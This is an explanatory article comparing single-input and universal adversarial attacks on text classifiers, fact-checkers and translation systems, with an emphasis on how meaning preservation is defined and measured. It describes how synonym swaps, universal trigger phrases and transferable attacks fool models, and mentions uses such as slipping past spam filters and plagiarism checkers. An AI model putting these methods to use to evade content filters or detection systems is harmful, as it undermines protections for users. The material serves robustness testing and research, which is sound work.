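# Single-Input and Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text: Coverage and the Preservation of Meaning

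## The two kinds of attack and the problem of meaning

An adversarial attack on a language system is a deliberate change to a text that makes the system answer wrongly, although a person reading the changed text would still give the original answer. The changed text is called an adversarial example. Testers make such texts to find a system's weaknesses, and a spammer might make one to get past a filter. A single-input attack, also called an instance-dependent attack, searches for a separate change for each text, while a universal attack applies one fixed change or rule to many texts. Universal attacks often alter the meaning of some texts because the same change is meant to suit them all, and the system's new answer to those texts may then be correct.

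### One film review, attacked in two ways

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might correctly label this invented review positive: "The story wanders, but the acting is superb and the last half hour is a joy."

An instance-dependent attack is designed for a single input, such as this review. The attacker deletes words one at a time, finds that "superb" affects the classifier most, and tries synonyms in its place until one of them, say "first-rate", changes the label to negative. The review is still positive, so the classifier is wrong and the attack has worked. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text, lists a method of this type among the standard baselines. The swap doesn't carry over to the next review, which may not contain "superb", so the attacker has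 to search again.

In a universal attack on the same classifier, the attacker looks for one phrase to put in front of every review, such as "Seen on a Tuesday evening:". Coverage is the share of inputs on which the same change fools the model, so a phrase that flips the label on 70 of 100 reviews has 70% coverage. A trigger is a fixed word or word sequence that an attacker adds to any input to cause a chosen wrong prediction. A universal attack can also be a rule, such as replacing "movie" with "film" wherever it occurs.

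Let f be the classifier, x a text and y its correct label. The instance-dependent attacker has one x and wants a changed text x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y, where y is still the correct label for x′. The universal attacker wants a single phrase t that can be placed in front of x so that f(t + x) ≠ y for as many x as possible, with y still the correct label for each t + x.

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. Language models cut a text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute a gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the model's error would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. The attacker can use the gradient to estimate roughly which replacement word will do the most harm, without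 running the model on the whole vocabulary. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, doubt that the assumptions behind this estimate hold in most cases, but they add that the searches usually succeed anyway.

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model. An attacker with black-box access can only submit texts and see the model's answers, sometimes with confidence scores, and so has to search by trial and error. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) rates black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface open to ordinary users.

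Either way, the instance-dependent attacker must run a new search for every input. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used some searches that could send thousands of queries to the model for a single example, which is partly why they tested only 1,000 examples. The universal attacker searches once, in advance, over a sample of texts, and afterwards only has to paste in the resulting phrase. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, point out that pasting it in takes no skill and no access to the model's workings, so one person can find a trigger and share it with everybody else. The person searching for a trigger doesn't always need access to the target's internals either. Attacks found on one model often transfer to another, so that person can search on their own model,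 trained on similar data.

Both kinds of attack are useful for testing. A synonym swap that changes the model's classification of one review exposes a weakness on inputs close to that review, but may reveal little about how the model handles others. A trigger phrase that changes the classification of most reviews can't depend on the details of any of them, so it must exploit a general pattern the model has learned. This is why Wallace and colleagues recommend triggers for analysing models as well as attacking them.

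### From images to text

NIST traces the earliest known attacks of this sort to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by two groups who showed that adversarial examples existed for the simple classifiers in spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) later coined the term "adversarial examples" for photographs altered with noise that the eye can hardly detect. A network that had correctly recognised the original photographs labelled the altered versions as ostriches, whatever they showed. Adversarial examples made for one network could also transfer to others. Images of handwritten digits made to fool one of six small networks produced error rates of 2% to 87% in the other five.

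Each of those images had its own noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, then found single patterns of noise that fooled a network on most natural images. They noted that the older attacks solve a new optimisation problem for each image, while theirs only adds a ready-made pattern. The same difference in computation applies to attacks on text.

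Neither kind of attack on images required much attention to meaning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example, a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to a person but gets a different label from the network. If the two pictures look identical, the correct label is the same for both, and limiting the size of the noise is enough to guarantee this.

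In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) explain why the definition used for images doesn't work for text. Readers will generally notice even one altered word or character, and there is no agreed measure of distance between sentences comparable to the size of the noise in an image. Changing one word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as in their example of "he's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial". *Evasion Attacks* concludes that a test of a language model has to check whether the meaning survived as well as whether the label changed.

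Jia and Liang, whose study NIST credits as the pioneering one for text, recognized this difficulty at the start and avoided it. They tested reading comprehension systems, which answer questions about a paragraph, on SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles in which every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Since most edits to a sentence change its meaning, they left the original sentences alone and added a new one about something else at the end. In one example, the system had to read a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks and name the one who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

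Across sixteen published systems, the average score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 75% to 36% when the attacker could try up to five added sentences and keep the most harmful. Human scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but Jia and Liang attribute most of that drop to ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to affect the score when only the worst of several attempts counts. With a single added sentence picked at random, people lost only 3.4 points, so the correct answer had largely stayed the same and the systems were in fact wrong.

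Universal attacks on text came in two forms. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published replacement rules in 2018, and in 2019 several groups published attacks that add the same thing to every input. One of these, by Behjati and colleagues, used a sequence of words that an attacker can add to any text. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, called it effective but unlikely to preserve the syntax or meaning of the original. They proposed instead to shift every token's embedding by the same small amount. Papers still use different terms for instance-dependent and universal attacks. Gao and Oates call the first kind "sample-dependent", Wallace and colleagues call the second "input-agnostic", and *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) discusses "instance-specific edits" alongside universal triggers. The distinction is the same in each,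 and it is still used for large language models, as in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026).

### The tasks

How easily a change to the text alters the right answer depends on the system's task. In sentiment analysis, the task in the film example, the system decides whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The right answer usually depends on many words together, so a stray phrase about a Tuesday evening doesn't change it, but a word like "awful" would.

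Changes in wording are more likely to alter the correct answer in natural language inference (NLI), where a system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails that a man is playing an instrument, contradicts that he is asleep and leaves open whether he is famous. Changing one word in the hypothesis can change the correct answer from any of these to another.

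Fact checking works in much the same way, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. The standard data set is FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. Other annotators then labelled each claim by whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or does not settle it, and later work usually writes these labels as SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO. The main difference from NLI is that in the full task the system must also find the evidence in a large body of articles.

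The labels can be hard to tell apart. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NOT ENOUGH INFO, not REFUTED, when the evidence is a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. When five annotators labelled the same claims, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is respectable for a task this difficult, but it means that the correct label is a human judgement, and that an attack can change it without anyone being quite sure that it has.

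Machine translation has no labels. An attacker may want to make the translation worse in any way, or to cause one particular error. Roth and colleagues retell an example of the second kind. An English-to-German system correctly translated "Save me it's over 100°F", but after the attacker changed 100 to 102, the German text gave the temperature as a mild 22°C. Although the error is obvious, Roth and colleagues note that the attack would not count if the input's meaning had to stay strictly the same, because 102 is not 100. Replacing "over" with "above" would be allowed.

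### When the right answer changes too

The word "not" causes the clearest problem. In an invented example, the claim is "The bridge opened in 1932", and the evidence states that traffic first crossed the bridge on its opening day in March 1932, so the right label is SUPPORTS. When the claim is changed to "The bridge did not open in 1932", the model switches to REFUTES. A tester who counts changed answers will record a successful attack, but the model's answer is correct because REFUTES is now the right label.

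A search for universal triggers readily finds such words, because they work on nearly every claim. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found that the most potent triggers against a fact-checking model were often negations such as "not", "neither" and "nowhere". A common trigger for turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES was "none", placed in front of the claim. They regard the result as a genuine REFUTES claim. "None" followed by a complete sentence is ungrammatical, so a reader has to guess what it means, but will probably read it as a denial. In that case, the model's REFUTES prediction is correct.

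During trials for FEVER, most of the annotators who wrote its claims struggled to negate a statement except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage it. Even so, *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) reports a finding by Schuster and colleagues that negation in FEVER claims correlates so strongly with the "refute" label that a system given only the claim can do as well as one also given the evidence. If a model has learned to answer REFUTES whenever a claim contains "not", adding "not" to a supported claim won't expose the defect, because REFUTES is then the right answer.

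Adding "not" without changing whether the claim is true would expose a model that relies on the word to predict REFUTES. For example, if the evidence says that a bridge opened in 1932, it still supports "The bridge opened in 1932, not 1933," and a model that answers REFUTES is plainly mistaken. But "not 1933" fits hardly any other claim. A harmless way to add the word has to be worked out for each claim, which requires an instance-dependent attack rather than a fixed trigger.

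Negation is the most obvious case, but not the only one. Gao and Oates also attacked a classifier that labels sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English. In one of their examples, the attack changed "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed", and the label changed from acceptable to unacceptable. The new label was correct, and they concede that one might expect low scores on this task for that reason.

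Atanasova and colleagues explicitly contrasted the two kinds of attack in terms of meaning. They observed that universal triggers for NLI change the meaning of the text, so that the model's prediction "remains correct". They credited Michel and colleagues with addressing this by considering only altered texts close to the original, but described that approach as one for instance-dependent attacks. They aimed to find universal triggers that also preserve the meaning, and tested the idea on FEVER. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) restates the contrast in almost the same words.

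Instance-dependent attacks have not solved the problem of preserving meaning. An attacker who works on one text at a time can check whether its meaning has changed, but many don't, or check it badly. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a study by Hou and colleagues in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the sentence's meaning.

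## How preservation of meaning is defined and measured

A figure like the 56.5% from Hou and colleagues depends on what the researchers count as a change of meaning and on who or what judges it. Papers on text attacks often require the altered text to keep the original meaning, but this can refer to any of three requirements.

### Three requirements and four constraints

Label preservation means that the correct answer for the changed text is the same as for the original. Semantic similarity is how close the two texts are in meaning, and naturalness is how much the changed text reads as if a person wrote it. A changed text can meet any one of these criteria and fail another.

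An attack can preserve a text's correct label without preserving its meaning, or the reverse. If an attacker changes "the acting is superb" in a film review to "the photography is superb", the review is still positive but the praise is for something else. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label. The paper also alters Shakespeare's line to "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", which reads as naturally as the original but means something different.

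Label preservation matters most to a tester who wants to know whether a model is wrong. An attack is a valid success if it fools the model and the original label is still correct. Semantic similarity matters mostly because the correct label seldom changes if the meaning doesn't. Naturalness matters when a person will read the text, as with a phishing email.

Morris and colleagues define a successful adversarial example as a changed text that fools the model and satisfies a set of constraints, which depend on the attacker's situation. They sort the possible constraints into four groups and show how changes to a single line of Shakespeare could violate each.

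| Constraint | What it requires | A change to "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "winter's" for "summer's" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compares" for "compare" |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | "5umm3r's" for "summer's", with similar damage elsewhere |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna" for "Shall I" |

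The requirements for an adversarial text depend on the attacker's goal. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who uploads an illegal PDF can ignore non-suspicion, because the people downloading it know the file has been altered and don't mind. Grammaticality and non-suspicion are both aspects of naturalness. Overlap with the original text is easy to compute, but it doesn't guarantee grammaticality, non-suspicion or preservation of meaning. For example, adding "not" to a claim reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all its characters in place.

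### Asking people

Human judgement is the usual standard for semantic similarity, but the result depends on what raters are asked. Morris and colleagues object to asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead ask raters whether they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4. To test non-suspicion, they mix real and altered texts and have judges guess which are which. If the judges are right only half the time, the alterations are undetectable.

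For translation, Michel and colleagues proposed a scale with six levels:

- 0: the meaning is completely different, or one sentence is meaningless
- 1: the topic is the same but the meaning is not
- 2: some key information differs
- 3: the key information is the same but details differ
- 4: the meaning is essentially equal, but some expressions are unnatural
- 5: the meaning is essentially equal and both sentences are well formed

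Levels 4 and 5 differ only in naturalness, so an average on this scale mixes two of the three requirements. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed.

Whether an attack counts as preserving meaning also depends on the cut-off. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had five people score sentence pairs from 1 to 4 and counted the meaning as preserved if the average reached 2.5, the midpoint. Morris and colleagues' threshold is well above the midpoint of their scale, so the same attack could pass under one rule and fail under the other. Herel and colleagues also asked whether the two sentences had "similar meaning", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues had warned against.

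Raters also often disagree with each other. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) showed people an original and an altered text together, with the changed words in colour, and asked how close the two were on a five-point scale. Three people rated each of 300 pairs of customer reviews, and all three gave the same score for only 7% of them. Most disagreements were small, with an average distance of about 0.6 points from the middle score. Some changes were plainly bad, such as one that turned "the us and china" into "the us and porcelain".

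### A score for attacks on translation

Machine translation has no labels to preserve, so Michel and colleagues compared how much an attack damages the input with how much it damages the output. For a source sentence x and its altered version x̂, the source similarity s_src(x, x̂) measures how much of x's meaning x̂ keeps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On the output side, y is a reference translation, y_M is the model's translation of the original sentence, and ŷ_M is its translation of the altered one. If s_tgt measures similarity to the reference, the relative loss of quality is

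d_tgt = (s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)) / s_tgt(y, y_M),

or 0 if the translation did not get worse. A translation whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.45 has lost a quarter of its quality, so d_tgt is 0.25. Dividing by the original score allows comparisons between languages that are easy and hard to translate.

An attack succeeds if s_src + d_tgt > 1, or equivalently d_tgt > 1 − s_src, so it must destroy more of the translation than of the source. If d_tgt is 0.25, the source similarity s_src must be above 0.75.

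Michel and colleagues used this score to compare three attacks, each of which replaced three words in every sentence. The first could use any replacement word, the second was limited to the ten words with embeddings closest to the original word's, and the third could only misspell words, mainly by swapping letters. The results below are for French-to-English translation by a word-based LSTM, an older type of neural network, with scores multiplied by 100.

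| Attack | Source similarity | Loss of translation quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| Character swaps | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

Only the character swaps score above 100. The unrestricted attack damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source slightly more than the translation. Restricting replacements to nearest neighbours raised source similarity by about three points and reduced damage to the output by ten.

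A sum above 1 doesn't guarantee that an attack preserved the meaning. An attack with a source similarity of 0.6 and a loss of 0.5 would pass, although it may have changed the sentence a lot. The threshold also doesn't carry over to classification, where the loss is 1 whenever the model's answer becomes wrong, so almost any change that flips the label would pass. Michel and colleagues say the threshold would have to be adapted for such tasks.

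The results also depend on the measure of similarity. Michel and colleagues tested three automatic measures from translation research against human ratings of 900 French pairs. BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share exactly, so a synonym counts as a mismatch. METEOR also matches synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word, but it needs dictionaries and other resources for each language. They adopted chrF, which compares short sequences of characters.

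In French, the correlations with the human ratings were 0.415 for BLEU, 0.440 for METEOR and 0.586 for chrF, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In English, they were 0.357, 0.478 and 0.497, and chrF's lead over METEOR was not statistically significant. The gap was larger in French partly because the French pairs included misspellings, which measures based on whole words handle badly.

Even the best of these correlations leaves about two thirds of the variation in human ratings unexplained. Michel and colleagues note that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78, but this doesn't show how many badly altered pairs also scored above 78. Short sentences can give odd results. In one of their examples, swapping letters in two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969" lowered the source similarity to 54, although a French reader would still easily understand the result. The translation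 of the altered sentence left out the month, yet its measured loss was zero.

### Similarity scores from sentence encoders

Most attacks on classifiers that check meaning at all use a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a whole sentence into one embedding. The score for two sentences is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings e and e′,

cos(e, e′) = (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖),

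which is 1 when both point in the same direction. The attack keeps an altered text only if the score is above a threshold.

Developers test encoders on semantic textual similarity (STS) by checking how well their scores for pairs of sentences correlate with the 0-to-5 scores people gave the same pairs. Morris and colleagues give a correlation of 0.782 for the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which many attacks use, and 0.865 for a version of the language model BERT trained for this task. These figures look much better than those for chrF, but they come from different data. Herel and colleagues left such benchmarks out of their evaluation because the sentences are unlike those that attacks produce.

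Sentence encoders can give sentences with opposite meanings a high similarity score. Herel and colleagues found that the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 it gave "so good" and "so tasty". They attribute this to how encoders are trained, which is largely by predicting words or sentences from their surroundings. Because "good" and "bad" occur in the same surroundings, they get similar embeddings.

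Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points to the STS scale itself as another cause. Scores on the scale reflect shared topic and details, but its definitions don't explicitly cover negation. Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine recent embedding models scored the headline as closer to the negation, and the ninth scored the two equally. Results were better in a larger test on sentence pairs that people had rated above 0.8, where the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time. But a filter that can't separate a negation from a good paraphrase in nearly a quarter of cases is still unreliable for catching an added "not".

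Raising the threshold helps only to a limited extent because each model has its own scale. Cao found that models of the E5 family gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people considered nearly unrelated, so 0.9 may be strict for one encoder and lenient for another. Morris and colleagues set their threshold at 0.98 after asking people which altered sentences kept their meaning. Their stricter attack then succeeded far less often.

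Researchers have also tried to fix the encoder. Herel and colleagues averaged the embeddings from seven classifiers trained on labelled data for tasks including sentiment and NLI. Their encoder lowered the similarity score for "good" and "bad" to 0.63 and raised the score for "good" and "tasty" to 0.95. The high score probably reflects that both words are praise, since a tasty film is not quite the same as a good one. For sentiment, this encoder may therefore measure label preservation more than semantic similarity. Cao leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations, but only for tasks where negation matters.

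### Second-order adversarial examples

An attack that uses an encoder as a filter accepts an altered text x′ when f(x′) ≠ f(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε, where f is the classifier, S the similarity model and ε the threshold. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that S, like f, can be fooled. In one example, the premise is that two bearded men sit side by side, and the hypothesis changes from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The NLI model correctly switches from entailment to contradiction. But the similarity score stays high, so the attack counts the switch as an error by the NLI model.

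Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, because it fools the similarity model and not necessarily the classifier. These cases may be more common than ordinary error rates suggest, because the attacker's search tries many candidates and keeps those that pass both tests, so it tends to find texts on which the similarity model is wrong.

To measure the problem, Morris ran two attacks at a range of thresholds. One replaced words with synonyms to fool a classifier, with the similarity model as its filter. The other attacked the similarity model itself by replacing at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. Morris then plotted the success of the synonym attack against the success of the antonym attack. The scaled area under this curve is 0 for a useless filter and higher for a better one. Across nine combinations of classifier and data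 set, USE scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words in context, scored lower every time, between 0.29 and 0.59, although earlier studies had found it the better measure of generated text.

At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, and Morris infers that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. This inference assumes that three antonyms always destroy the meaning. In one of Morris's examples, "please those who love" certain films becomes "displease those who hate" them, and the two changes partly cancel out. Synonym swaps can also alter the meaning when the synonym belongs to another sense of the word. The comparison between USE and BERTScore is therefore more convincing than the estimate of how common second-order examples are.

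### Discounting the examples that are wrong

Another approach is to let the attack run and then correct its score for bad examples. The best-known measure of this type is potency, which the organisers of a 2019 contest used to rank attacks on fact-checking systems. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, describe the contest, in which some teams built systems and others tried to break them with up to 1,000 new claims each. The measure itself comes from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. For an attack a and a set of systems S,

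potency(a) = c_a × average over S of (1 − score of the system on a's examples).

The score is the share of claims that a system labels correctly and, where the label requires it, supports with the right evidence. The factor c_a is the share of the attack's examples that people judge correct. A correct example is grammatical, has the right label and follows the task's guidelines.

The discount can reverse a ranking. In the paper that introduced the measure, an automatic paraphrasing attack had the highest average error rate, 65.64%, but only 34% of its claims were correct, so its potency was 22.32%. Handwritten rules had an error rate of 63.16%, but 89.5% of their claims were correct, so their potency was 56.53%. Unaltered claims from the test set had a potency of 43.46%, about twice that of the paraphrases.

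| Attack in the FEVER 2.0 contest | Average error rate | Correct examples | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79% | 85% | 67% |
| CUNLP | 69% | 81% | 56% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Hand-written rules (baseline) | 60% | 82% | 50% |

The error rates here are each attack's potency divided by its share of correct examples. Team NbAuzDrLqg caused slightly more errors than TMLab but finished well behind because a third of its examples were faulty. Some of its claims were too vague or hedged to meet the guidelines.

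Potency requires the label to be correct, but it can differ from the original label. An attacker may change "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which the evidence refutes, to "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", as long as the new label is SUPPORTED. This handles the added "not" by relabelling the claim instead of preserving its meaning. If the attacker adds "not" but keeps the old label, the example is incorrect and gets no credit.

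The formula can give credit to an attack with no valid successes, because it multiplies two averages over all the examples. Suppose that half of an attack's 100 claims have the wrong label, and that the systems are counted as failing on exactly those 50. The error rate and the share of correctly labelled claims are both 50%, so the potency is 25%. Herel and colleagues avoid this by having people rate a sample of the successful examples and counting only those that kept their meaning. They call this measure the real attack success rate.

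### Newer automatic checks

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, researchers have recently looked for automatic checks that are more sensitive to what a sentence asserts. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of clinical language models, uses NLI instead of similarity scores to verify its reworded inputs. NLI has a clear advantage with negation, since "The bridge did not open in 1932" contradicts the original claim however many words the two share. The paper supports its choice by citing Morris and colleagues as finding that 38% of altered texts changed the meaning, but in the original study 38% was the share with new grammatical errors. The choice is still reasonable given what Cao found about negation. However, NLI models are also common targets of attacks, so a change that fools the target may also fool the checker.

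Other researchers ask a large language model to judge directly whether two texts mean the same thing. Tran (2026) had the open model Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs for *perturber*, a software tool with 68 ways of altering a text. On average, the model judged that meaning was preserved in 67% of the alterations meant to preserve it and 15% of those meant to change the content. The first figure was lowered partly by alterations that put an emotional statement or a persona in front of the text, which a judge can fairly read as a different message.

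A judge could also score well by approving texts that have hardly changed, so Tran pairs its verdict with edit distance, the number of characters that differ. Cosine similarity would have been less useful here because it correlates with the judge's verdict (0.57). The gap between 67% and 15% shows that the judge can tell the two groups apart, but it doesn't measure how often people would agree with the judge. The judge accepted one pair in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which is hard to see as the same question.

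*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) used a language model to judge whether altered questions kept their meaning, then had people check 50 of the accepted questions from each of three collections. The raters found the meaning intact in 98% and 94% of the questions from the two arithmetic collections, and in 88% of those from the third, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. These rates are high, but the samples are small and the raters looked only for substantial differences. Because they saw only questions the model had accepted, the result does not show how many good ones it rejected.

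Language-model judges don't remove the problem of second-order examples either. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that small changes to a text can manipulate the judges' verdicts, and that how robust they are depends heavily on the prompt's wording and the choice of model. A tester who relies on such a judge therefore still needs people to check a sample of the attacks it approves.

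## Why one change for all inputs is harder than one change for each

If an instance-dependent attacker and a universal attacker both search the same list of changes perfectly, the universal attacker cannot have a higher rate of valid successes.

### The two rates compared

Let D be the set of changes open to both attackers, such as all phrases of up to three words to put in front of a text. Write δ(x) for the text x after the change δ, and S(x) for the set of texts that keep the label of x. With f as the classifier and y as the correct label of x, define

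v(δ, x) = 1 if f(δ(x)) ≠ y and δ(x) is in S(x), and 0 otherwise.

A score of 1 is a valid success. The best rates the two attackers can reach are then

single-input rate = average over x of [ max over δ in D of v(δ, x) ]

universal rate = max over δ in D of [ average over x of v(δ, x) ].

The formulas differ only in the order of maximizing and averaging. The single-input attacker chooses the best change for each x and then averages the results, while the universal attacker chooses the one change with the best average over x.

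The universal rate can't be higher than the single-input rate. On each input, any change δ in D scores at most as high as the best change for that input, so its average score over the inputs is at most the single-input rate. This includes the change the universal attacker picks. The two rates are equal only if a single change works on every input that any change in D could validly fool.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, make the same comparison for image classifiers, using the size of the model's error instead of v. They also consider an intermediate attacker, who may choose a different change for each input, but only among changes that fool at least k inputs. They prove that as k rises, the error this attacker can cause falls or stays the same, but is never below the universal attacker's error as long as the best universal change fools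 at least k inputs.

"Universal vulnerability" is easy to confuse with "universal perturbation". *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines universal vulnerability as the case where every input has some perturbation that fools the model, and notes that a universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools the model on most inputs. A tester who finds an attack for every sampled text has evidence of universal vulnerability, but may still have no single change that works on more than a few of the texts.

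### A worked example

Suppose there are four inputs and three possible changes, a, b and c.

| Change | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Raw success | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | valid | fooled, label changed | fooled, label changed | fooled, label changed | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| b | valid | valid | not fooled | not fooled | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| c | not fooled | not fooled | valid | not fooled | 1/4 | 1/4 |

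Change a has a raw universal success rate of 4/4, but the model's new answer is wrong only on x₁. Change b has the best valid universal rate, 2/4. The single-input attacker uses b on x₁ and x₂ and c on x₃ but has no valid change for x₄, so the valid single-input rate is 3/4.

A tester who counts only changed answers would give both attackers 4/4 and conclude that one shared change works as well as a separate change for each input. An attacker who searches for the highest raw rate would pick a, whose valid rate is half that of b. To find b, the search must account for the labels from the start.

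An attacker who is allowed to keep two changes and try both on each input can use b and c to recover the full 3/4. Sets of rewriting rules are based on this idea.

### Images have the same limit everywhere

Limiting the size of the noise is enough to keep an image's label, and the same limit works for every image. Valid and raw success are therefore the same, and the attacker only has to find a pattern that fools the network.

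Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern v that changes the network's answer on at least a chosen share of images and satisfies ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, where ξ is the permitted size. Their algorithm builds v from many single-input searches. It starts with v = 0 and goes through a sample of images one by one. Whenever an image plus v still gets its original label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would push it across the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels. The algorithm adds this change to v and, if v is now too large, brings it back within the limit. It makes several passes and stops once v changes the network's answer on the target share of the sample.

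The algorithm computed each pattern from 10,000 images and could change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The patterns changed the answers of six networks on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used. For one network with 1,000 classes, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the answers on more than 30% of the 50,000 images. Later methods have reached higher rates, such as the 97.4% that *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists for a network where the original algorithm reached 78.3%.

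These patterns work because the directions in which a small change fools the network are similar from one image to the next. In a test on one network, a universal pattern fooled the network on 85% of images, while a random pattern of the same size fooled it on only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then computed the smallest change that would fool the network on each of many images, and found that most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of other images.

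A universal pattern is still much larger than a perturbation made for one image. The pattern in that test had a length of 2,000 (the square root of the summed squares of all its pixel changes), compared with about 50,000 for a typical image. For images of the size these networks take, the paper's estimates imply that a perturbation made for one image needs a length of only about 50. The universal pattern is roughly 40 times as long, but people still barely notice it.

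Zhang and colleagues give another explanation, which is more relevant to text. A universal pattern designed to make a network label images "sea lion" contains shapes that, when magnified, look like a sea lion to people too. The network responds to these shapes and treats the photograph behind them almost as noise. In an image, the shapes can be too faint to see. An attacker can't make a word faint, so a word that strongly pushes the model toward the wrong label may also suggest that label to a reader.

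### In text, the limit depends on the sentence

Whether an added word is harmless depends on the text around it. Adding "only" to the front of "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" leaves the claim true, because she was the sole winner that year. Adding it to "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" makes a true claim false, because she shared that prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. Both edits add one word, so a limit on edit size can't distinguish the harmless edit from the harmful one.

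A universal attacker who wants every claim to keep its correct label has to find a single change that alters none of the labels, and each additional claim can rule out more candidate changes.

Gao and Oates tried to give text a limit like the one for images by applying the same shift to every token's embedding. On film reviews, the largest shift they tried cut a classifier's accuracy from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random shift of the same size did not lower it. They measured how noticeable the shift was by comparing each token's five nearest neighbours before and after it. On average, about 84% of the neighbours stayed the same, so the shift was small by this measure.

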